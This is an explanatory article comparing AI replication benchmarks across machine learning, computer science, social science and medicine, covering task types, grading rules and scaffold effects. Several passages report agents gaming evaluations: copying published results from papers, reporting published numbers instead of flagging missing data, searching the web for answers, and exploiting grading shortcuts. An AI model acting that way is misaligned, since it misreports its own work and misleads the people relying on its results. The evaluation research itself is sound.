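# Replication benchmarks outside machine learning as comparisons for ML research capability

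## What replication benchmarks ask of an AI agent

A replication benchmark gives an AI system a published scientific paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Many of these benchmarks use papers from machine learning (ML), the field that produces AI systems, partly to find out how much AI research AI could do by itself. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), for instance, proposed their ML benchmark, *PaperBench*, as a measure for the safety frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

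An AI agent may score well on replicating ML papers because it is good at research, meaning it can read a method, turn it into an experiment and notice when something has gone wrong. It may also score well because its training data included a lot of ML code. Scores on ML papers alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but scores on papers from astrophysics, economics or antenna design might, because replicating those papers takes the same general steps but different software and background knowledge. For example, ML experiments share fairly uniform software, while an antenna result may require building and solving an electromagnetic model in a specialist simulator (UniPat AI, 2026, *PaperBenchX*). If the skill is general, an AI that does well on ML papers should do about as well on equally difficult papers from other fields, so the comparison depends on matching the papers' difficulty.

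### Agents, scaffolds and three kinds of task

Replication benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a shell (a command line for running programs), a code interpreter and files. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the output, and the model continues until it submits an answer. The software that supplies the tools, prompts and loop is called the scaffold.

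Scaffolds strongly affect scores. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting on the same 39 tasks in two scaffolds. It solved 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that researchers had written for this kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold isn't simply bad. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold, so a comparison between fields is hard to interpret if the scaffold also changes.

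Replication benchmarks set three kinds of task:

- Rerunning means obtaining a paper's results by running the authors' own code on their data. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, set this task.
- Reimplementing means writing new code from the paper's text to obtain its results, without the authors' code.
- Replication with new data means testing the paper's claim on data that the original study did not use.

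Rerunning the original code mostly means fixing software problems such as missing packages, old versions, and file paths that exist only on the author's computer. Reimplementing also requires interpreting the paper, because no paper contains everything its authors did. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it and argue that whoever replicates it must explore to recover the missing details. Testing a claim on new data also requires finding a suitable dataset and judging whether the claim held up in it.

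Benchmark makers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently, so the terms don't reliably identify the task. Siegel and colleagues use "reproduce" for running released code, while *PaperBenchX* uses it for working without the authors' code. Starace and colleagues call that second task "replicate", as do Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *ReplicationBench*, a test on astrophysics papers. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, reserve "replicate" for work with new data.

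Researchers used "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently before AI agents existed. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes communities that use the two words interchangeably and others that use them in directly opposite senses. The report itself uses "reproducibility" for work with the same data, methods and code, and "replicability" for studies that each collect their own data. The ACM, computing's main professional society, had its definitions the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match other fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). The two organizations' definitions still differ, since writing new code for old data can "replicate" a computational result by the ACM's definition but fits neither of the National Academies' terms neatly. The terms "rerunning", "reimplementing" and "replication with new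 data" avoid this problem, and "replication benchmark" here means a test of any of the three, whatever its makers call it.

### One paper, from selection to submission

In an invented paper, two economists collect accident records from 60 towns over 24 months, or 1,440 town-months. They estimate that a night bus service reduces night-time road accidents by 12.0%, with a standard error (the statistical uncertainty of the estimate) of 3.0 percentage points. The reduction is 18.0% on weekend nights and 6.0% on weekday nights, each with a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. The economists also drop public holidays from the data but forget to mention it in the text.

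Benchmark makers first select suitable papers, usually ones with obtainable data, numerical results, a manageable amount of computation and some assurance that the materials produce the reported results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, plus a few tasks where missing materials made the result impossible to obtain. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) used 48 papers that a human replication institute had already rated fully reproducible. When an agent fails on papers screened this way, the fault is more likely to lie with the agent than with the paper.

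Including only papers with working code excludes the messier part of the literature. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that such a benchmark cannot show how agents perform on the rest. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large ML conference, and sorted them by what the authors had released. For each paper, they also chose one target in advance, the experiment that needs the fewest resources but still supports the central claim. In the bus paper, that would be the experiment that produces the −12.0% figure.

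Benchmarks also differ in what they give the agent. If the agent gets the paper's text, data and code, its task is to rerun the analysis. Without the code, it has to reimplement the analysis. If it gets neither code nor data and has to test the claim on a new sample, such as other towns, the task is replication with new data. Some benchmarks also provide part of the computing environment. *PaperBenchX* supplies working simulators, whereas an agent in RECLAIM installs everything itself.

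These choices can change scores a lot. The strongest agent in RECLAIM, built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers released with code, data and trained model weights, 27% of those missing the weights, and 12% of those without code. The three groups contain different papers (33 or 34 each), so differences between the papers may explain some of the drop. The drop from 41% to 12% is too large to attribute to chance, but the drop from 41% to 27% could be due to chance.

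Benchmark makers then have to hide the paper's results from the agent. An agent that can read "−12.0%" in the abstract can copy it into its submission, as Kohler and colleagues often saw in early versions of their set-up. They fixed this by having one language model extract a description of the methods without any results, along with a blank copy of each table. The agent under test fills in the blanks and never sees the paper. Falck and colleagues black out only the figure that the agent has to recreate.

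*PaperBenchX* instead leaves published values visible, but the evaluators delete the agent's outputs, rerun its code from scratch in a clean environment with no network connection, and grade only what this second run generates. This guards against results the agent merely asserted, but does less to stop an agent from adjusting its analysis until it gets the known number, which is one of Kohler and colleagues' reasons for withholding the paper. Masking also can't remove answer memory, a model's recall of a paper's published results from its training data.

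Benchmarks also limit the agent's time and computing power. Falck and colleagues allow 60 minutes and a seventh of one graphics processor (GPU). This tight limit makes experimental design part of the test, because the agent must design a faithful smaller version of any experiment that does not fit. Time limits in *PaperBenchX* run from 4 to 72 hours. RECLAIM allows up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, but its agents used only 1,888 of 10,208 hours across all 400 attempts. A generous limit like this puts more weight on whether the agent keeps working.

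### The same attempt under three grading rules

Suppose the agent reimplements the bus study. Since the text never mentions the holidays, it leaves them in and counts them as weekdays. It gets these results:

| Result | Paper (standard error) | Agent | Same as printed? | Within 10%? | Within 1.96 standard errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town-months | 1,440 | 1,440 | yes | yes | yes (exact) |
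| Effect, all nights | −12.0% (3.0) | −11.4% | no | yes | yes |
| Effect, weekend nights | −18.0% (4.0) | −18.0% | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect, weekday nights | −6.0% (4.0) | −5.0% | no | no | yes |

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a paper counts only if every required result is right. If a result must exactly match the printed one to be right, this attempt scores zero.

A tolerance is how far a reproduced number may lie from the published one and still count as correct. Three of the four numbers pass with a tolerance of 10%, and all four pass with a tolerance of 1.96 standard errors, the half-width of a conventional 95% confidence interval. A benchmark can use a tolerance to judge each number and an all-or-nothing rule to combine the results, in which case this attempt would fail at 10% and pass at 1.96 standard errors.

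The wider tolerance accepts any weekday effect between −13.84% and +1.84%, so an agent would pass on that line even if it found that night buses slightly *increased* accidents. Benchmark makers set tolerances in different ways. Siegel and colleagues derive theirs from the spread of three manual reruns, while Ye and colleagues use values that the papers' authors supplied.

A rubric is a list of weighted requirements, and the rubric score is the weighted share of them that an attempt meets. For example, a rubric might give 20% for assembling the accident data correctly, 10% for handling the holidays as the paper did, 30% for specifying and running the right statistical model, and 10% for matching each of the four printed results. The agent misses the holidays requirement and matches only two of the results, so it scores 20 + 0 + 30 + 20 = 70%. Starace and colleagues arrange their rubric as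 a tree, in which items with nothing below them pass or fail, and every other item's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it.

Benchmarks with rubrics often also report a full-success rate, the share of papers or tasks that meet the threshold for a complete reproduction. In *PaperBenchX*, a task must score above 90% to meet it. The bus attempt's score of 70 would be included in the average, but the attempt would not count as a full success.

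So one piece of work has earned 0%, 70%, 75% and 100%. Real results spread out in much the same way:

- In Kohler and colleagues' tests the best agent got the sign right for 91% of regression coefficients and landed within 1.96 standard errors for over 80%, but matched only a little over 40% exactly after rounding. These figures leave out coefficients that the agent never produced, and guessing "positive" every time would have got 68% of the signs.
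- Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered 93.4% of individual tasks correctly but got every task right for only 78.0% of papers. For OpenAI's Codex the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%.
- The highest average rubric score in *PaperBenchX* is 59%, and the highest full-success rate is 14%.

A headline percentage means little until one knows which of these rules produced it.

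Who applies the rule matters as well. A short program can compare numbers, but rubrics usually need a judge, which is usually another language model. RECLAIM's judge agreed with human graders on which attempts had succeeded at an F1 of 0.82. (F1 falls when the judge misses successes or counts failures as successes; 1 is perfect.) That seems good enough for comparing groups of papers, but less so for judging a single paper.

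*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reduces replication benchmarks to three checks: the rubric passes, the output matches, or the repository runs. The last is by far the weakest because, as *PaperBenchX* points out, a simulation can run without errors and print plausible numbers for the wrong physical system.

Replication with new data needs a different answer key, since nobody expects other towns to give exactly −12.0%. Nguyen and colleagues use the verdicts of human teams who wrote down beforehand what would count as success, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Of their 39 claims, 20 met the criteria, so an agent that always answered "it replicates" would be right about half the time.

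### Why the papers come from computational fields

Ye and colleagues chose astrophysics partly because most of its researchers do their daily work entirely on computers, so an agent can have all the necessary tools inside a closed-off computing environment. The same reasoning applies to the other benchmarks. Nobody has to culture cells or recruit patients during the test, and when the task is to rerun or reimplement a study, the published result serves as the answer key. ML is unusually well suited to this kind of test, both because the work can be done on a computer and because there are published results to check against.

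This limits what the comparison can show. The "other fields" are the parts of science whose working methods most resemble those of ML, and success in them is not evidence that an agent can do laboratory work. AI-for-science papers, which apply ML to a problem in another science such as chemistry or materials, are even closer to ML because they use many of the same tools. Falck and colleagues train their agent on ML papers and test it on AI-for-science papers.

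A published number is an imperfect standard for grading a replication. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment, but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reruns on the same machines, so they could not separate the agent's errors from differences in hardware or random seeds.

Suppose, then, that an agent scores 60% on a set of ML papers and 40% on a set from another field. There are three candidate explanations:

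- The agent has one general skill, and the papers from the other field are harder.
- The agent is more familiar with ML, either through answer memory or through tool familiarity, which is skill with a field's languages, libraries, file formats and conventions that comes from having seen many examples.
- The gap comes from the way people built the benchmarks, through a confound: a difference between the two groups of papers other than their field, such as whether the agent receives the code, that could by itself produce a gap in scores.

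## Rerunning released code in computer science, social science and medicine

CORE-Bench (Siegel et al., 2024) covers papers from computer science, social science and medicine. The same agents attempted all of them under the same rules, which removes several of the confounds in comparing separate benchmarks. The agents did best on the computer science papers. Computer science is the closest of the three fields to ML (it includes ML and other areas), so this result seems to support tool familiarity as an explanation.

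The gap between computer science and the other two fields may not come from the fields themselves, because the computer science papers also differed in programming language and in the kind of question the agents had to answer. The difference in questions alone could explain a sizeable gap. Agents have since reached nearly perfect scores on the three fields combined, which leaves little room for a gap between them.

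### How CORE-Bench works

The papers come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their code, data and software environment as a "capsule" that other people can run. Siegel and colleagues kept 90 of the site's 5,090 capsules, of which 37 were from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Among other things, a capsule had to belong to a public paper, use Python or R, include a README (a file of instructions), run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, and give nearly the same results every time.

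Starting from capsules that already worked saved a lot of labour, because checking one arbitrary paper can take hours and human teams in many fields often fail to reproduce results even with the original code and data. It also means the papers are unusually tidy. Alizadeh and colleagues object that all 28 social science papers come from one highly standardized repository, which is part of why they built a separate benchmark for that field.

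The selection was also much narrower in computer science than in the other two fields. CodeOcean had 1,259 computer science capsules in Python or R, 270 from social science and 128 from medicine. CORE-Bench contains about 3% of the computer science capsules, 10% of the social science ones and 20% of the medical ones. If the researchers favored papers with clear, well-organized output, they could be far more selective in computer science.

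Each paper has between one and eight questions about its code's output, with 181 questions in total. The answer to a text question might be a neural network's test accuracy, which the code prints in the terminal, while the answer to a figure question might be a correlation that appears only in a plot. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly, and each paper has at least one question whose answer is hard to guess.

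Each paper appears at three levels of help, which makes 270 tasks:

- **Easy:** the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- **Medium:** the agent gets a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for rebuilding the software environment, and instructions for using it.
- **Hard:** the agent gets the code, the data and the README. It has to install the software and work out which command to run.

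Siegel and colleagues developed their agents on half of the papers and tested them on the other 45. The best agent in 2024, CORE-Agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 60% of the Easy tasks, 58% of the Medium ones and 21% of the Hard ones. AutoGPT, the general-purpose agent they had adapted to make CORE-Agent, passed 36%, 38% and 7% with the same model.

Scores barely fell between Easy and Medium, so agents had little trouble running code in a ready-made environment. They had more trouble installing the software, and would repeatedly try to install the same library until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 only increased GPT-4o's Hard score on the development papers from 26% to 31%. The agent was also inconsistent, solving 31% of the Hard tasks at least once over three runs but only 9% every time.

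### Why the computer science papers came out easiest

Figure questions were much harder than text questions. At the Easy level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 87.9% of text questions and 59.3% of figure questions correctly. For a figure question, the agent has to find the right image, often among dozens of files, and then read it. In one task, the answer was in a file named Figure_A17, but the agent looked at Figures 2 and 3 instead.

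Most of the computer science papers had only text questions. Most of the papers from the other two fields had only figure questions. One can estimate how much this matters by supposing that the field makes no difference at all and that success depends only on the type of question. A text-only paper then has an 87.9% chance of success and a figure-only paper 59.3%. A paper with both types requires both answers, so its chance is 0.879 × 0.593, or 52.1%. For computer science this gives

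(25 × 0.879 + 9 × 0.593 + 4 × 0.521) / 38 = 77%.

The same sum for the other fields comes out much lower:

| Field | Text questions only | Figure questions only | Both | Predicted Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25 papers | 9 | 4 | 77% |
| Social science | 6 papers | 19 | 3 | 65% |
| Medicine | 5 papers | 16 | 4 | 64% |

So a gap of about 13 points would appear even if the agent were equally good at all three fields.

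This rough estimate uses figures from Siegel and colleagues, but they did not make it themselves. Their computer science counts add up to 38 papers, although the benchmark has only 37 in that field. Dropping one paper from any column leaves the prediction at 77% or 78%. The estimate also applies success rates from the 45 test papers to all 90.

The calculation makes a bigger simplification by giving each paper one question of each type, when papers have two questions on average. This makes the predictions too high. They imply 70% overall, but the agent scored 60%. If every text-only or figure-only paper had two questions, with independent chances of success, the predictions would be 65% for computer science and 46% for each of the other fields, or 54% overall. The agent's actual score lies between the two overall predictions, and the gap between computer science and the other fields is larger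 in the second version, at about 18 points.

Adjusting for question type also can't fully separate its effect from that of the field, because 25 of the 36 papers with only text questions are from computer science. If those papers were easier for some other reason, such as familiar libraries, the success rate on text questions would be higher, and an effect of the field would be counted as an effect of question type. The mix of questions is enough to produce a gap of this size, but that doesn't prove it was the cause.

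The difference between fields could also be due to chance. The test set has 18 computer science papers and 27 from other fields. With a pass rate near 60%, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 15 points, so even a 25-point gap could come from which papers happened to be chosen. The error bars in Siegel and colleagues' chart of scores by field don't include this uncertainty, because they show only how much results varied over three runs on the same papers.

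Siegel and colleagues' CORE-Bench is too small for a conclusive comparison of fields on papers with the same language and type of question. Its 45 papers are spread over three fields, two languages and two types of question, which averages fewer than four papers for each of the twelve combinations. Users can already select the tasks for such a comparison with a version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, which lets them filter by field and language and leave out tasks with figure questions.

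### The gap between Python and R

Siegel and colleagues attributed the computer science result to programming language. Agents did much better on Python tasks than on R tasks, and the code for computer science papers was disproportionately in Python.

Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between Python and R, and neither has much to do with how familiar models are with R. Many R capsules produce an entire manuscript as a PDF, which the agent has to search for the answer, and R packages can take much longer to install. Still, models have seen a great deal of Python, and the expectation that they write it better than R is common enough that Nguyen and colleagues test a mode in which the agent must translate a study's code into Python before running it.

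The language gap also overlaps with the gap between question types. An answer in a PDF manuscript is harder to extract than one printed in a terminal, whatever language the code is in. Adding a Python effect to a text-question effect would therefore count some of the difficulty twice.

Results from within a single field are a better test because they remove differences between fields. In Alizadeh and colleagues' social science benchmark, Claude Code got 100% of Python tasks right, 94.4% of tasks in Stata (a commercial statistics package) and 91.9% of R tasks. Python scored higher than R, as usual, but the gap was small. Codex had the opposite result, with 69.1% on R and 40.0% on Python. It failed to get the code running at all on 25% of Python tasks, compared with 9.6% of R tasks.

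Python's share of the training data alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, because only one of the two leading agents shows that advantage. But the 49 Python tasks come from very few papers, only four of which use Python alone, so one or two awkward repositories could have caused Codex's low score. The language gap seems to depend heavily on the agent and the particular repositories.

In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), where agents judge whether social science papers are reproducible, all three agents were significantly more accurate on papers with R code than on papers with Stata code. They also did worse when a paper mixed several languages. Tool familiarity could explain these results, but Stata may also be harder for an agent to run without a licence, and mixed-language projects may have more parts that can break.

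### From 21% to nearly 100%

Scores on the Hard level rose slowly at first. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) tested nine models on it with two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and a general-purpose one, using the same software to launch and record every run. By late 2025, the best result on their *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard was 51%, from Claude Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent.

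Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, and its score went from 42% to 78%. The leaderboard's team checked the failures by hand and found that the automatic grader had rejected valid answers on eight tasks. A ninth task needed a dataset that was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, and in December 2025 the team announced the result under the title *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

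The errors went unnoticed earlier because, when the best agents scored about 20%, most runs failed during installation, before the agent had an answer that could be misgraded. Stronger agents also found valid solutions that the benchmark's makers had not expected.

Nadgir and colleagues then went through the agents' logs systematically, using language models to flag suspicious runs and checking those by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks. One question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key held the lowest. They also found 20 tasks, including four of those 15, that an agent could solve by a shortcut. In one, the agent had to name the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the order in which a popular Python plotting library assigns colours. In the old scores, the errors made agents look worse than they are and the shortcuts made them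 look better.

The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, drops 16 original tasks, repairs 15 and adds 10 new ones, leaving 39. Scores stayed near the ceiling even without the shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score, and several OpenAI agents in Codex CLI missed only one task. GPT-5, the oldest model in that scaffold, passed 84.6% of the tasks.

### The size of the scaffold effect

The jump from 42% to 78% came from changing the scaffold and leaving the model alone. Other models reacted very differently to the same kind of change:

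| Model | Version of the Hard tasks | CORE-Agent | Model maker's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | original | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | original | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | original | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | v1.1 | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | v1.1 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | v1.1 | 51% | 95% |

The largest effect is about 44 points, for GPT-5.4, and the effect is reversed for two of the models. Some of the Claude comparisons also involve different reasoning settings. Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent nearly doubled between the original benchmark and v1.1, but the rise has no single clear cause because the task list and grading both changed, and the run settings may have changed too.

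Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, where it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much output.

Their logs give some idea of how a scaffold can do this. Agents in Codex CLI usually found and fixed the fault in broken code, while agents in CORE-Agent were much more likely to abandon the original code and write their own. Targeted fixes led to a correct answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewrites. The difference was just as large on the 26 papers where Nadgir and colleagues saw both strategies, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because agents rewrite code that is especially hard to fix.

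One of the computing tasks, which involved a classifier written in PyTorch, a standard ML library, shows the contrast. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found broken links to the data, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model, with the same knowledge of PyTorch, ran the script, diagnosed a crash, changed one setting and got the right answer.

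In the logs, GPT-5.4 tried to read an image in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Many "figure" questions don't require looking at a figure, because the agent can compute the value from the data behind the plot or find it in the code's output. Answers read from an image were correct 93% of the time after a clean run of the code, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code and fallen back on the image.

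In the 2024 results, the question mix put social science and medicine at a disadvantage because the agent used then was bad at reading plots. An agent that reads the underlying numbers instead avoids much of that disadvantage without being any better at medicine or vision. So at least some of a gap between fields can come from how the agent approaches the task, which a scaffold can change.

### Whether a gap between fields survives near the ceiling

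The best agent passed every task, so its scores do not differ by field or language. An agent that missed one of the 39 tasks could show only a small gap. Version 1.1 has 13 computer science tasks, 10 from social science and 16 from medicine. The gap between fields would be largest if the missed task were in social science, where the agent would score 90%, against 100% in the other two. With 18 Python and 21 R tasks, the largest possible gap between languages is under 6 points.

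Weaker agents could still do worse in some fields or languages than in others. GPT-5 missed six tasks, and most of them could be medical papers in R. Nadgir and colleagues report how many tasks each field and language has, but not how agents scored on each, so we can't tell. Their examples show that R packages still cause trouble. On one drug-sensitivity paper, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could not compile an R package, rewrote the analysis with different data preparation and got the wrong value.

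They also tried 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve agents, all in Codex CLI, scored between 84% and 100% on these tasks and between 85% and 97% on v1.1. The averages are 91% and 94% respectively, a difference of less than one task out of 19. This is weak evidence against the field having a large effect on how well agents rerun code, because with 19 tasks the 95% interval around a score of 89.5% runs from 69% to 97%.

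Two fields can both reach 100% accuracy even if the agent needs five minutes for one and an hour of failed installations for the other. Comparing costs can reveal such differences. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run than GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, although both scored 97.4%. They report only each agent's overall costs, but they released their logs, so someone could work out whether R papers or medical papers take more effort to get right. That analysis would now be more informative about familiarity than another accuracy score.

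Repeated runs are still useful. Nadgir and colleagues ran five of the Codex CLI agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than random guessing. An agent can therefore rerun a paper's code reliably without its stated confidence helping a person decide which of its results to check.

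The high scores show that current agents can rerun tidy, working code in all three fields when the job takes under 45 minutes and the target is a few specific numbers. Rerunning code is mostly software repair, so agents could find it easy even in a field they find hard to understand.

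## Reproducing and replicating social science papers

Four social science benchmarks leave agents progressively more of the work, from getting old scripts working to judging whether a claim holds in new data. Most of the original researchers used Stata or R, while most ML research uses Python, so familiarity with ML code should help an agent less here.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What it has to supply | Best agent in the original test | Result |
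|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Data and code | A working run and answers about its output | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 93.4% of tasks right |
| *REPRO-Bench* | Paper, data and code | A judgement of how well the paper reproduces | REPRO-Agent with GPT-4o | 36.6% of papers rated correctly |
| Kohler and colleagues | Data and a description of the methods | New code | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 91% of coefficients with the right sign |
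| Nguyen and colleagues | Paper and one of its claims | A search for new data, a plan, a run and a verdict | ReplicatorAgent with GPT-5 | 76.9% of verdicts right |

The results don't show which benchmarks are harder, because the models range from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to models from 2026, and each row has its own grading rule.

### Running the authors' code

SocSci-Repro-Bench, by Alizadeh and colleagues, covers 54 papers from political science, psychology, sociology and communication, on topics such as polarization, misinformation and hate speech. The agent gets the authors' data and code, without titles, names or result files, and answers 221 questions about what the code produces. Of these, 89 require a number, such as a coefficient to three decimal places, and 87 require a comparison within a plot, such as which measure has the highest coefficient. Another 29 are yes-or-no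 questions, which an agent could often guess.

An agent can give a wrong answer because it made a mistake, or because the paper's materials no longer produce the published result. Alizadeh and colleagues manually ran each paper's code three times to guard against the second problem. For example, they dropped a question about a study of vaccine misinformation on Facebook because the runs gave different results (2.32, 2.34 and 2.38).

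Ten tasks, for which the right answer is "No Data", test whether agents notice when a result is impossible to obtain. For example, one paper about cheating in online surveys used a German and an American sample, but its public files contain only the German one. The agent should report 0.236 as the proportion of German respondents who cheated at least once, and answer "No Data" for the Americans. The questions offer "No Data" as a possible answer, which makes the task easier than noticing the gap unprompted.

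Both agents got all ten of these tasks right. On the whole benchmark, Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) scored 93.4% and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) scored 62.1%. Claude Code produced an answer for every task, while Codex produced none for 17.8% of them, which accounts for nearly half of its errors.

Codex's errors also clustered in particular papers. It answered every question correctly for 35.8% of papers. With about four questions per paper, randomly scattered errors would have reduced that to about 14%. The same calculation for Claude Code gives 76%, close to its actual 78.0%. Codex's clustered errors are consistent with software failures, because one script that won't start can make an agent miss every question about a paper.

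The causes were mostly mundane. Scripts pointed to folders such as "C:/Users/" on the author's computer, needed unlisted R packages, or called functions that work only inside RStudio, a program for writing R code. Claude Code fixed such problems without help.

The two agents had different instructions, so the comparison between them isn't entirely even. Codex scored only 47.2% with Claude Code's prompt, so Alizadeh and colleagues gave it a longer one with advice on fixing paths and packages. They also told Codex to write a new script and to convert any Stata code to R. Rewriting the code could have introduced new errors, since agents that rewrote code on CORE-Bench got the right answer much less often than agents that made targeted fixes.

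GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62.1% here but 97.4% on the corrected version of CORE-Bench, another test of rerunning, with nominally the same scaffold, Codex CLI. The materials here were messier, and the prompts and settings differed. Since the same model's scores on two such tests can differ by 35 points, a single score is not a reliable measure of an agent's ability in a field.

Alizadeh and colleagues then gave the agents the original papers as well. Overall scores rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. But on the "No Data" tasks, Claude Code fell from 100% to 63.3% and Codex to 90.0%. The agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the data was missing.

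In a further test, the agents had the papers and a prompt to try defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code scored 70.0% on the "No Data" tasks and Codex 60.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute both declines to the prompt, but Claude Code had scored slightly lower with the paper alone. Only Codex's score fell further when the prompt was added. The sample is small, with ten tasks and three runs of each, but the scores support hiding the published results when the aim is to test independent work.

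### Judging whether a paper reproduces

In *REPRO-Bench*, the agent has to decide whether the results of running the code agree with the paper. It gets the paper, the authors' data and code, and a list of the main findings, and returns a score from 1 to 4:

- **1:** the main findings do not reproduce (20 papers).
- **2:** the code contains minor errors or inconsistencies that leave the main findings standing (36 papers).
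- **3:** the analysis is right, but the paper reports it slightly wrong (8 papers).
- **4:** the main findings fully reproduce (48 papers).

One paper with a score of 2 treated missing values for gender inconsistently. One with a score of 3 rounded 3.848 to 3.9, apparently by rounding it to 3.85 first.

The correct scores come from public reports by people who tried to reproduce the papers. Most of the 112 papers come from one large reproduction project in economics and political science. The benchmark's makers added 20 papers with known problems, including seven retracted ones, so that half the papers have a score of 1 or 2.

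*REPRO-Bench* tested three agents, all running GPT-4o. The best, CORE-Agent, was right for 21.4% of papers. The paper compares this with 25% for random guessing, but giving every paper a 4 would be a stronger baseline, correct for 48 of the 112 papers (42.9%).

CORE-Agent's accuracy was low partly because it returned a valid score for only 52 papers. It got 24 of those right, or 46%. The benchmark's makers then added instructions to CORE-Agent, including one to save a dummy score before starting work, and called the result REPRO-Agent. REPRO-Agent returned scores for 104 papers and got 41 right. Overall accuracy rose to 36.6%, but accuracy among the returned scores fell to 39%. The improvement therefore seems to come from answering more often, although the additional papers may also have been harder.

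*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents to set up the software, run the code, judge the results and write a report. Its accuracy was 21.9% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier result. If that earlier result is REPRO-Agent's published score, PaperRepro scored 50 papers correctly, only two more than always answering 4 would. But always answering 4 never identifies a bad paper, so accuracy alone understates the value of an agent that finds some of them.

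Agents that gave a 1 to a fully reproducible paper most often did so because they couldn't find a file. In one case the data was in the package but not in the folder where the code ran, and two agents concluded that it was missing. Another agent saw no output on the screen because Stata had written its error messages to a log file, and it wrongly decided that the results were inconsistent.

The agents also missed real problems, often because they skipped a step. When they gave a 4 to a paper whose findings did not reproduce, they had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of cases. They also tended to read whole code files instead of the relevant parts, which made errors harder to spot.

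Zhang and colleagues describe further obstacles in the same papers. Some scripts need an intermediate dataset that another script creates, and the papers' authors don't always state the order in which to run them. Others display a figure on the screen without saving it, which leaves the agent nothing to compare with the paper.

Alizadeh and colleagues object that scores on this benchmark reflect both the quality of the materials and the ability of the agent. That is a fair criticism of it as a test of running code, but a test of whether agents can recognize a bad paper has to include some bad papers. The more serious limitation is the age of the model, GPT-4o, which also did badly on CORE-Bench. Newer agents have nearly solved CORE-Bench, so the low scores here are weak evidence of how well current agents judge papers.

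### Writing the analysis from a description of the methods

Kohler and colleagues withheld the papers' original code from the agents. They started with 59 papers that the Institute for Replication, a network of social scientists, had reproduced perfectly, and kept the 48 that had enough data and readable tables. All 48 are in economics or political science. The agents had to write Python, while the original code was mainly in Stata for 56.3% of the papers, mainly in R for 27.1%, and mainly in Python for none.

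The agents had to fill in 222 blank tables with 5,149 regression coefficients, the estimated effects that most of the claims rest on. Each number got an A if it was within 2% of the published value, a B within 20%, a C within 40%, a D within 60%, and an E if it was further off or had the wrong sign. Missing numbers got an F.

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The share of coefficients with the right sign ranged from 78% to 91%. GPT-5.4 had both the highest share, in the open-source coding tool OpenCode, and the lowest, in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. An average run took 35 minutes and cost $7.54 in OpenCode, compared with 8 minutes and $1.11 in mini-SWE-agent. The extra work per run may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

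Whole tables were harder than single numbers. The best agent averaged an A on just over a fifth of tables and at least a B on more than 60%. Tables of descriptive statistics, such as averages, were easier than tables of estimated effects.

When Kohler and colleagues counted missing coefficients as wrong, the best agent's score for signs fell from 91% to 73.7%, slightly below Claude Code's 74.8%. The stricter count is sometimes too harsh, because some packages lacked data that any agent would have needed to fill in every cell. The fairest figure lies somewhere between 73.7% and 91%.

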